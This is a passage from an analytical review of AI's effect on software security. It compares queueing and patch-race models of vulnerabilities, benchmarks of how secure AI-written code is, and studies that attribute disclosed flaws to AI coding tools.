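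Some defenders may not search at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations slow to adopt new technology, objects that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gets further ahead.

### Tools that keep finding more

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, doubted that searchers get close to finding everything. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and modelled the number of finds in week t of a search as

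R = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the number of flaws found in the first week, and α (alpha) measures how quickly the searcher runs out of flaws to find. Studies of simple automated testing, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs, found values of α between 2 and 4. For people paid to report flaws through bug bounty programmes, α was about 0.4.

When α is above 1, the total number of finds approaches a limit. When it is below 1, the total keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With Lohn and Jackson's figures for bug bounty hunters (C = 6, α = 0.4), a program would yield about 1.2 flaws a week after a year and 0.5 a week after ten. They also considered an AI tool that starts at the same rate but has an α ten times smaller. It would find about five a week after a year and nearly as many after ten.

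Lohn and Jackson warned that such creative tools could be counterproductive because the tools would keep finding flaws that defenders have to manage and attackers can exploit. They preferred faster tools for checking software before release, since these find many flaws early and then stop finding new ones. But a more creative attacker could still find others after release.

Lohn and Jackson's curve has no term for repair and no upper limit on the number of flaws. They accepted that real software cannot have infinitely many, but saw no sign that human searchers were close to finding them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached a more hopeful result by assuming a finite number of flaws that attackers and defenders could both exhaust. The two pairs disagree largely about how many flaws remain after the easy ones are gone, and the older studies of falling discovery rates could not settle this.

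### The race to install a patch

In the same paper, Lohn and Jackson modelled what happens once a flaw is public. They calculated the share of machines that attackers could break into on a given day by multiplying the share that have not installed a patch by the chance that somebody has written an exploit.

The model's inputs come from earlier studies. It covers the 22% of flaws that were patched after disclosure, since the other 78% already had a patch by then. Half of all machines install a patch within about 100 days. The chance that an exploit exists rises quickly and then levels off, because nobody ever writes one for some flaws. The exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

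Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time. Writing patches instantly made little difference because most of the wait comes from installation, but writing exploits instantly made the early weeks much more dangerous. If AI wrote both instantly, half the machines would still be open to attack on day 100. CSET's summary of *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* puts the increase over the original case at 30%. It also estimates that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%.

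The value of μ depends on when a repair counts as complete. When counting flaws in a project's source code, a repair is complete when maintainers publish it. For users, it is complete only once they install it, so a company with hundreds of old servers can have a much lower μ than the maintainers whose software it runs.

### When both sides speed up

Even if AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, exploits can become more frequent. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. In the starting case, 5 flaws arrived and 2.06 were exploited per unit of time. When arrivals, attacks and repairs all became four times faster, the queue stayed the same length but exploits rose to 8.24. When repairs stayed at the old speed, exploits rose to 13.23.

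The rise to 8.24 is exactly fourfold because every process runs four times as fast. Each flaw is as likely as before to end in an exploit, but four times as many flaws arrive in the same time. The increase therefore depends on the assumption that AI also quadruples arrivals, which Yun and colleagues define to include both newly created and newly discovered flaws.

The example also starts with enough capacity to repair flaws only half as fast as they arrive. The queue stays finite only because the model removes a flaw once it is exploited, whereas a real flaw remains until somebody fixes it. Yun and colleagues say their insights also hold if flaws can be exploited repeatedly, but in this example the queue would then grow without limit.

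In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), exploited flaws remain until the patch is ready. New flaws arrive at a constant rate, the defender finds each one after a random delay, and the discovered flaws wait in line for repair. Meanwhile, attackers gather at each flaw, attract more attackers, exploit the flaw and leave. As in Faghani's long-run condition, the repair line is stable only if flaws arrive more slowly than the defender can patch them.

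Cosandal and colleagues add a stricter condition. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and the spare repair capacity, μ − η. In their main example, attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. They then double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, along with the defender's rates of discovery and repair. Spare capacity rises to 1.20, but attacker growth reaches 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50. The average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and collect very many attackers.

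This result depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which they exploit the flaw and leave, so attacker growth more than triples. If attackers also finished twice as fast, their growth rate would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If new flaws also arrived twice as fast, the average would return to 34, with twice as many flaws. The infinite average also requires attacker numbers to grow exponentially for as long as a flaw is open. In a second version of the model, attackers lose interest over time and the average stays finite.

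The advice about budgets is more robust. A defender with a fixed total capacity for discovery and repair keeps exploits lowest by first setting aside enough repair capacity to cover incoming flaws, then splitting the rest equally between finding and fixing. This holds however attacker numbers grow, as long as their growth does not affect how long repairs take.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines who should get a new AI model first. In its scenario, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. An attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each step succeeds with some probability each week. A panel of five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated these probabilities for five AI models from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude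 Mythos Preview.

When both sides used the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 on the study's damage scale. They fell to 9.47 when the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the previous model. In the main calibration, the developer's best policy was to give defenders a 24-week head start.

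Landolt and colleagues blame the defender's longer list of tasks, but the panel's estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the Mythos Preview probabilities, an attacker would need about 7 weeks to produce an exploit for a single flaw, and a defender would need about 10 to release a patch. Under the GPT-4o probabilities, the attacker would need about 39 weeks and the defender about 35. The defender had more steps in both cases, but the panel rated newer models as having improved more at writing exploits than at writing or testing patches. The results therefore depend heavily on ratings that one language model gave to others, although a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials that varied those ratings.

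### Where the assumptions differ

| Model | New flaws | Who finds a flaw first | When the flaw stops being usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghani | Keep arriving | The defender | When repaired on the affected system |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | None | Either side | As soon as the defender finds it |
| Lohn and Jackson (patching race) | None | Already public | As each machine installs the patch |
| Yun and colleagues | Keep arriving | Not modelled separately | At the patch or the first exploit |
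| Cosandal and colleagues | Keep arriving | Either side | When the patch is complete |
| Landolt and colleagues | None | Either side | Gradually, over nine weeks after the patch |

Garfinkel and Dafoe get the most favourable result for defenders, but they leave out both new flaws and the wait for repairs. Lohn and Jackson's race model is the only one in the table that bases patch installation on how long many separate machines took to update. Landolt and colleagues also include installation, but they assume that coverage rises steadily until every machine is patched, so no machine stays unpatched for years.

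None of these models makes the number of new flaws depend on the number of fixes, although a patch can introduce a flaw of its own. This is easy to add to the worked example. If each fix brings in φ (phi) new flaws on average, the backlog can stay under control only if

η < (1 − φ) × μ

If maintainers can make 30 fixes a month (μ = 30) and introduce one new flaw for every five fixes (φ = 0.2), they can keep up with 24 flaws a month from other sources. If AI drafts patches faster but people test them less, μ and φ may both rise. If μ doubled to 60 and φ rose to 0.6, the limit would still be 24.

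The models also treat repair capacity as steadier than it is. Yun and colleagues fitted their model to 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than they would be if the chance of repair were constant, and estimated capacity varied about ninefold between periods. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) also reports bursts of arrivals, very long repairs and prolonged backlogs in real data. A project can therefore have enough capacity on average and still be behind for months after a burst of AI findings. When Yun and colleagues replayed the open-source data and varied the repair effort over time, the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% without a larger total budget. Real maintainers would find this harder, since a volunteer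 project cannot easily save up working hours for a busy month.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that the balance between offence and defence can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the incentive to attack. Even with an agreed definition, Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it further towards defence whichever side it favours. Comparing η with μ is a narrower question that avoids the problem of definition, but it needs measurements. Faghani suggests estimating μ from records of completed repairs, and η from how often a company releases software and how many defects turn up afterwards. The open-source data can help estimate μ but not η, because they date each flaw from its report and not from the change that introduced it. None of the six models has a measured value for η, with or without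 AI-written code.

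## Controlled tests of the security of AI-written code

One of the factors behind η is the number of flaws per unit of code, which researchers can measure fairly directly. They give a language model programming tasks and count how often the code it writes is insecure. The same method can show whether a newer model, a security instruction or a round of review lowers the rate.

### From prompt to verdict

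For example, a task might give the model the start of a source file with an unfinished function. A comment says the function should add the time to a message and write it to the log, the file where the program records events, but does not mention security. Once the model has completed the function, a functional test sends an ordinary message and checks that the right line appears in the log. A security test then sends a message that contains a line break. If the function writes this message unchanged, the log gains an extra line that looks genuine, so an outsider could forge records, a flaw known as log injection. The function passes both tests only if it records ordinary messages correctly and keeps the message with the line break to a single entry.

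Other studies use static analysis, in which a scanner inspects the code without running it. The scanner looks for known insecure patterns, or traces whether outside input reaches a sensitive operation without being cleaned first. This takes little effort and works on fragments of code, but a scanner can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of AI-written programs, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

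*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), an early study of the coding tool GitHub Copilot, found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. The study relied largely on a scanner to detect vulnerabilities. The 2021 version of Copilot is obsolete, but later tests follow much the same design.

### Veracode's scanner test

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has tested more than 100 models. Its *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. The flaws are log injection, SQL injection (outside input alters a database query), cross-site scripting (outside input runs as code in another user's browser) and weak encryption. Each task is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment. The model fills in the missing part without any security instructions,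 and Veracode's own scanner checks the result.

The 11 models in Veracode's latest round, in summer 2026, had an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in its first report a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored the year before. Across all the models Veracode has tested, general-purpose models average 52% and models specialised for coding average 51%.

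In Veracode's test, models pass 87% of the encryption tasks and 83% of the database tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. Each kind of flaw makes up a quarter of the test, so a model that got every encryption and database task right and all the others wrong would score 50%. Six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode concludes that security has stalled, but the flat average seems to come mostly from two kinds of flaw that models have nearly learned to avoid and two that they still usually introduce. The same models would have scored much higher overall on a test with more database tasks.

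Veracode did not test whether the code worked, so a model could pass by leaving out the risky operation. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode's press release for the results, recommends the company's own products as a remedy, so Veracode has a commercial interest in a poor score. However, it publishes enough of the design for readers to see where the score comes from.

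### Tests that also check whether the code works

Vero and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, asked models to write something larger, the complete server side of a web application. The benchmark has 392 tasks, made up of 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks. It tests whether each application works and then attacks it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks, and on average the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Scores have since risen. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, quotes BaxBench's published result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote code that was both correct and secure 56.1% of the time.

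Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three successive versions of seven model families. They asked each of 32 models for 100 solutions to each of 119 short tasks in five programming languages, then ran functional and attack tests on all 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest version produced more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did, but security still lagged behind function in all of them. When the newest flagship models had a single attempt per task, the share of code that worked exceeded the share that both worked and was secure by 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the smallest gap, and by 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest.

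The share of working programs that are insecure can fall even when the gap between the rate of working code and the rate of code that is both working and secure stays the same. Google's flagship model wrote working code 69% of the time in early 2024 and 94% two years later, while the gap stayed close to 30 points, so the insecure share of its working programs fell from about 44% to about 30%. This share matters more than the gap for the stock of flaws, because people mostly release code that works.

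These results only partly conflict with Veracode's claim of a stall. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and covered 31 kinds of weakness, many of which had room for improvement. They also found hardly any improvement on log injection in any model family. They tested the code by attacking it while it ran, so Veracode's poor scores on log injection are probably not just a fault of its scanner.

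Newer models can also bring back old flaws. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that models handled worst. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on tasks where a user can tie up the program's computing resources. The earlier models had used a plain text search, while the newer ones chose a more flexible method that users can abuse.

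The choice of programming library can affect security more than the choice of model. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm before it accepts a signed token, so nearly every model named one. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application and ran 33 attack tests on the results. The scores also depended mostly on the framework the application used.

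### Coding agents in real projects

A coding agent can read a project's existing files, run tests and revise its own changes, so it has much of the context that a single function lacks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a test of agents on 200 feature requests from open-source projects. Human programmers' original code for each request had turned out to be vulnerable. In the paper's later conference version, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%.

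Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs the SusVibes tasks on new models and publishes the scores. The models it has tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) covers GPT-6 Astra.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
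| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

The secure share of working code has roughly doubled since Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of the rise may come from a different test setup, because Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practice and leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers unreasonably strict. Opus 5 has about the same secure share as Fable 5.1, so Fable's lead comes from writing working code more often. Results also depend on the agent software. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for working code in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, although its secure scores in the two were within two points of each other.

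The projects and their later fixes are public, so a model may remember the answer. Endor Labs removes solutions it thinks an agent recalled or looked up. According to Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), this lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%, which Endor Labs later revised to 36.9%. Without these removals, Opus 5 would have come first. Endor Labs also found that an earlier scoring rule had passed one solution as secure although it failed the required security test.

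Other tests built from real projects also give low scores. *RealSec-bench* (2026) found that no model's first attempt was both correct and secure more than 6% of the time. In a test of 105 C and C++ tasks, the best agent scored 23.8%, according to Papernotes' summary, *SecureVibeBench*. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the benchmarks' settings differ too much to compare their scores directly. It lists one benchmark with 450 newly written tasks, which should reduce the chance that models remember the answers.

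Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, collected nine short scripts of the kind office workers might request from a chatbot, for jobs like sending a batch of emails or sorting files. The scripts came from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code to list the vulnerabilities in each and reported that every script contained exploitable ones. But they capped the list at five per script, and the total reached the maximum of 45, so the near-equal counts for the three chatbots may reflect the cap more than the code. The list also includes unused code and a missing time limit on web requests, which are often ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

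### Trials with human programmers

Veracode did not give human programmers the same 80 tasks, so its 44% failure rate does not show that AI writes less secure code than people. Two trials from 2022 compared people working with and without an AI assistant, and their conclusions differed.

Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of students without one.

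The trials measured different things, so both results could be right for their own setting. In Perry's tasks, one decision, such as which encryption method to use, often determined whether the answer was secure, and a participant who accepted a bad suggestion failed. Sandoval's task required handling memory correctly over many lines of C, where students make many mistakes without an assistant. Perry's participants also typed requests to the assistant, while Sandoval's received suggestions as they wrote. Both samples were small, and both assistants ran on models that are now obsolete.

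Newer benchmarks do not settle the dispute, since they test models without people. SusVibes includes only requests that human programmers had answered insecurely, so the original programmers score zero by construction. Fable 5.1's 37% does not show whether it is safer or less safe than a typical programmer, because a different person given the same requests would probably have got some of them right. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, argues that earlier benchmarks made a fair comparison of humans and agents infeasible. Its own test reconstructs the moment at which a human programmer introduced each flaw. This gives the agent a more realistic starting point, but the tasks are still a selection of human failures.

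A fair trial would give experienced programmers and current agents a random sample of ordinary work and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

### Security instructions

Test prompts usually do not mention security, so a model may fail because it cannot write secure code or because the prompt did not ask for it. Farinha tested this by giving models a list of relevant security requirements before they wrote any code. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. Solutions went from passing none of the nine log injection tests to passing all nine.

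Veracode attributes the log injection failures to an architectural limitation, since a model that sees only one function cannot tell whether a variable holds outside input. Farinha's result suggests that this is too pessimistic, because a model can clean the input without knowing where it came from, and the models did so once they were given the requirement. However, the result rests on only nine tests, and the requirements came from Farinha's own security manual.

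The added security also meant that less of the code worked. On the same Python tasks, the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 42% to 34%. The share that passed both the functional and security tests rose from 20% to 31%, but that rise could be chance. In 28 BaxBench scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5, the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, and the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the losses came from the benchmark itself. For example, one application rejected the functional test's password because it was too short.

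The combined score understates the improvement for the stock of flaws, because working but insecure applications, which somebody might release, fell from 9 to 3. What happens to the extra broken applications is unknown. A developer who asks the model to get them working might lose the added protection.

Results on other tests vary. Opus 4.5's score on BaxBench rises from 56.1% to 68.6% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the attacks will target, although no real developer would have such a list. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) found that detailed written requirements produced a smaller gain, from 77% to 84% of 221 tests. On SusVibes, Zhao reported that security hints improved security by only about 3 points and reduced working code by up to 7 points. *RealSec-bench* found that security prompts helped some models but made others do worse by breaking their code. The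 gains seem larger on small, self-contained tasks than in large projects, where an agent may know the name of a weakness but not which of many files needs protection.

### Review and revision

AI review before release is another way to lower the rate of vulnerabilities. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write short Python programs for 26 prompts, ten times per prompt for each of two review methods. In the first method, a separate language model reviewed each program and sent its findings, with background on the weaknesses involved, to the model that had written the code, for repair. The number of problems found by two scanners fell by 42% on average. In the second method, the writing model also received the scanners' original findings, and the number fell by 57%. Some of the extra improvement is unsurprising, since the model had seen results from the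 same scanners used to test its repairs.

Between 15% and 22% of revisions, depending on the model and method, introduced at least one new kind of finding. These new findings made a large difference for Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts. In the test with the AI reviewer alone, the model's 260 programs started with about 213 findings. By Surikov's figures, revision removed roughly 85 and added 67, so the total fell by only 9%. Surikov attributes the small gain to the clean first drafts, but the new findings also offset most of the repairs.

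In the queue model, where φ is the number of new flaws per fix, this is a φ of about 0.8. The average over all four models is about 0.3. These figures are based on scanner findings, which may include false alarms, so they do not measure φ for real flaws. They do show why more revision does not necessarily make a program safer. Once a program is fairly clean, another round has few flaws to remove and can still add new ones. Scanning after each round, with the option to keep the earlier version, would limit the damage.

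Human review has become a larger share of the cost. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions to the SusVibes tasks for about $10 each. The same run required about $7,800 of human review, because a reviewer has to read every patch to learn which are secure. Review therefore costs more than $100 per secure patch, over ten times as much as writing it. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which sells tools for this problem, but the arithmetic applies to anyone whose reviewers have to read patches to tell good ones from bad.

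### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow, while a test tries only a limited number. A program called a proof checker can confirm each step of the proof. A correct proof that a program never reads or writes memory out of bounds rules out that class of flaws in the proved code.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that prevented a proof.

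The proofs cover only the properties that someone has stated, so they do not guarantee security overall. For instance, they show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of processor, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. A proof about memory also does not rule out a log injection flaw, or a program that shows one customer another customer's records.

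Applying this work to old libraries can reduce the stock of latent flaws. It would lower the number of flaws per unit of new code only if developers also proved new code before release or built it on proved libraries. The signature example suggests that building on safer libraries could be effective, because AI models often use the methods that a library makes easy.

### From a test score to an introduction rate

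Test designers deliberately choose tasks that are likely to produce security flaws. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice by adjusting programming tasks to a model's ability, so that the model can usually produce working code but often makes security mistakes. A scanner flagged all but 5% to 10% of the programs written by two small models. Such tasks are useful for testing remedies, which requires flawed code to fix, but the results also show that a designer can produce almost any failure rate by changing the tasks.

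Using a test score to estimate how often a model introduces vulnerabilities requires knowing how often ordinary programming involves a comparable risk. Suppose a model fails 44% of tasks that involve a security choice. To take two invented frequencies, if one function in 100 involves such a choice, 1,000 functions will contain about 4.4 flawed ones, and if one in 1,000 does, they will contain about 0.44. Neither estimate accounts for later review or for the extra code people write because AI makes it easier.

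A failed test also doesn't prove that released software has an exploitable flaw. The function may receive only trusted input, another part of the program may clean the input first, or the project may never release the code. A program that passes can still be vulnerable, because each security test checks only for particular weaknesses. Veracode left out flaws that can't be fixed without knowing how the whole application should behave, such as which files a user may open. These flaws can't be assessed fairly by testing a single function, and AI-written programs may contain many of them.

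## AI-written flaws observed in real projects

Studies of real projects avoid the main weakness of controlled tests, because nobody picked the programming tasks for being risky. But researchers have to work out whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, with a date, a short message and the name of the person who submitted it. If an AI tool wrote the change, the commit only sometimes includes the tool's name.

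### Two ways to identify AI-written code

One way to identify AI-written code is to look for traces of the tools. Many coding agents sign a commit as co-author, submit it from their own email address or leave configuration files in the project. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, notes that code-completion tools leave no explicit traces. Developers commit suggestions from these tools under their own names, and they can delete an agent's signature, so this method misses a lot of AI-written code.

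They can also produce false matches. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for traces of agents in security fixes, warns that nobody verifies these fields and that tools such as Claude and Devin share their names with people. Even a genuine signature does not show which lines the tool wrote.

Counts based on traces also overrepresent tools that add their names to commits and pull requests (proposed changes). Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. A tool that never adds its name would be missing from that total, however many people used it.

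The other method is a classifier, a program that estimates from the code itself whether a person or a model wrote it. A classifier can cover unsigned code, but the files it flags wrongly can outnumber those it flags correctly. Suppose AI wrote 100 of a project's 1,000 files, and a classifier flags 80% of the AI-written files and 20% of the human-written ones (these numbers are invented). It would flag 80 AI-written files and 180 human-written ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged files would be human work.

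Classifiers for detecting AI-written code may improve. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) scored 97.2% on a combined measure of accuracy when identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. Telling agents apart from people is a different task. The study also warns that a dataset of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests contains AI-written code, so comparisons between "AI" and "human" code may have AI-written code on both sides. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect agents' commits that carry no signature.

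### Flaws sorted by a classifier

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five existing detectors of AI-written text into one classifier. They applied it to commits from January 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records, pairing each vulnerable piece of code with its patched version.

This method attributed more than 75% of the flaws to people. The classifier attributed between 25% (in Java) and 45% (in TypeScript) of files to AI, so AI appears to have written a larger share of the files than of the flaws. This is weak evidence that AI-written code is safer, because disclosed flaws often sit in code that is years old, and the files include documentation, which AI often writes and which rarely contains a vulnerability.

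The classifier's accuracy is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and on files that 11 language models had generated, and it classified 71.8% of them correctly. Its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human-written files and missed about 28% of the AI-written ones.

With that error rate, the classifier would attribute about 29% of the flaws to AI even if people had written every line. It attributed less than 25%, so it must have made fewer false matches on the vulnerable code than in the test. Nobody has measured how many fewer, so the true share could be anywhere in a wide range that includes zero. Another reason for doubt is that Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

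They also calculated a "net impact score" for each programming language:

score = AI's share of flaws introduced − AI's share of fixes

If AI introduced 20% of the flaws in a language and wrote 15% of the fixes, the score would be +5 percentage points. The highest scores were +7.6 for C# and +4.9 for PHP, both often used for web applications. C++ scored +2.7, C +2.5 and Rust +0.4.

Because the sample pairs each flaw with its fix, a positive score means that AI introduced more of these flaws than it repaired. For C#, the difference is about 8 flaws in every 100. But the sample leaves out every flaw that is still latent or unfixed, so we can't tell from the score whether AI is increasing the total number of flaws that exist. The score also isn't adjusted for how much code AI wrote. Since a patch may change only a few lines, the classifier often judges two nearly identical pieces of code. If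 adding a security check makes code look less like a model's work, the classifier can label the flawed version AI and the fixed version human even when the same author wrote both.

Wang and colleagues also contradict themselves. They report a positive score in every language, meaning that AI introduced more flaws than it fixed. But in their analysis over time, AI's share of fixes was 3 to 5 points higher than its share of introductions throughout 2022, and it was still higher in 2023 and at the end of 2024. They do not reconcile the two results. Because the gaps are a few points and the classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the study does not show whether AI introduces more flaws than it fixes.

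Flaws that the classifier attributed to AI were about as severe as those it attributed to people, with median ratings of 7.0 and 7.1, but attackers could reach more of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%). That could be because developers use AI more for web software. Wang and colleagues also found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which they attribute to developers using the same models. If they are right, attackers and defenders who find one such flaw can search for copies in other projects.

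### Code that carries an AI label

Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub projects. According to Surikov's summary, 12.1% of the files contained at least one detectable weakness, and Python had the highest rates whichever tool wrote the code. The 12.1% rate is far below the 44% of tasks that models fail in Veracode's test, as expected, since most files involve no risky choice. But it doesn't measure η either. Some public files are exercises or abandoned experiments that nobody released, and we can't learn much about AI from the figure without a rate for human-written files in similar projects.

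*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, makes a comparison for bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities. It traced bug fixes by people back to the commits that had last changed the faulty lines. Commits by AI agents turned up there less often than chance would predict, which the study attributes to developers mostly giving agents bug fixes and maintenance work. People had also had less than a year to find mistakes in the agents' commits, since the late 2024 edition of the data contained none from Claude Code, Google's Jules or GitHub Copilot's agent.

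### Tracing disclosed flaws back to a tool

Georgia Tech's Systems Software and Security Lab runs the best-known tracker of disclosed flaws in AI-written code, Vibe Security Radar. For each published security advisory, the tracker looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, then uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It checks that earlier commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the flaw or merely touched the same file.

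The tracker can make mistakes at each step. The history may point to the wrong commit, and the lab says its language model may misjudge borderline cases. The tracker also cannot examine flaws that have no public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned had a public fix, according to the tracker's public dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 for all of 2025, bringing the total to 74. Of these, the lab rated 14 critical and 25 high risk. The total had reached 78 by 24 March, when the dashboard's coverage ends.

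Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 March cases (77%), according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. This does not suggest that its code is worse than other tools', because Claude Code also accounts for most of the traceable agent output.

These cases are a tiny share of all disclosed vulnerabilities. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) cites Google's count of about 5,045 disclosures in January 2026, so that month's 6 AI-linked cases were about 0.12% of the total. If March had at least as many disclosures, its 35 AI-linked cases were at most 0.7%.

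Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. The lab believes that AI wrote much of OpenClaw, but it could confirm only about 20 cases because the project's developers removed most of the traces. If AI had written all 300 flaws, the true figure for OpenClaw would be 15 times the confirmed one.

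The example shows that the tracker can miss many cases, but it is a weak basis for a multiplier. OpenClaw stands out for its heavy use of AI and its missing signatures, so other projects may have a much smaller gap. OpenClaw also accounted for more than a quarter of the 74 confirmed cases and five of the ten most recent flaws on the dashboard. Some of the rise since January may come from close attention to this one popular project. Even if the estimate is right, ten times the March count would be no more than about 7% of that month's disclosures, under the same assumption about the total.

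Zhao told The Register that the low count reflects blind spots in detection, not safer code. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits, Zhao argued, so if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 flaws, its code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than people's. But the tracker can only assess advisories with a fix, and 78 cases are about 0.7% of those. Much of the roughly sixfold gap between 0.7% and 4% could come from timing, because the 4% refers to recent commits while the advisories cover code of every age. The count therefore does not show that AI-written code is safer, but it could be low for reasons other than missing signatures.

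### Figures from private code

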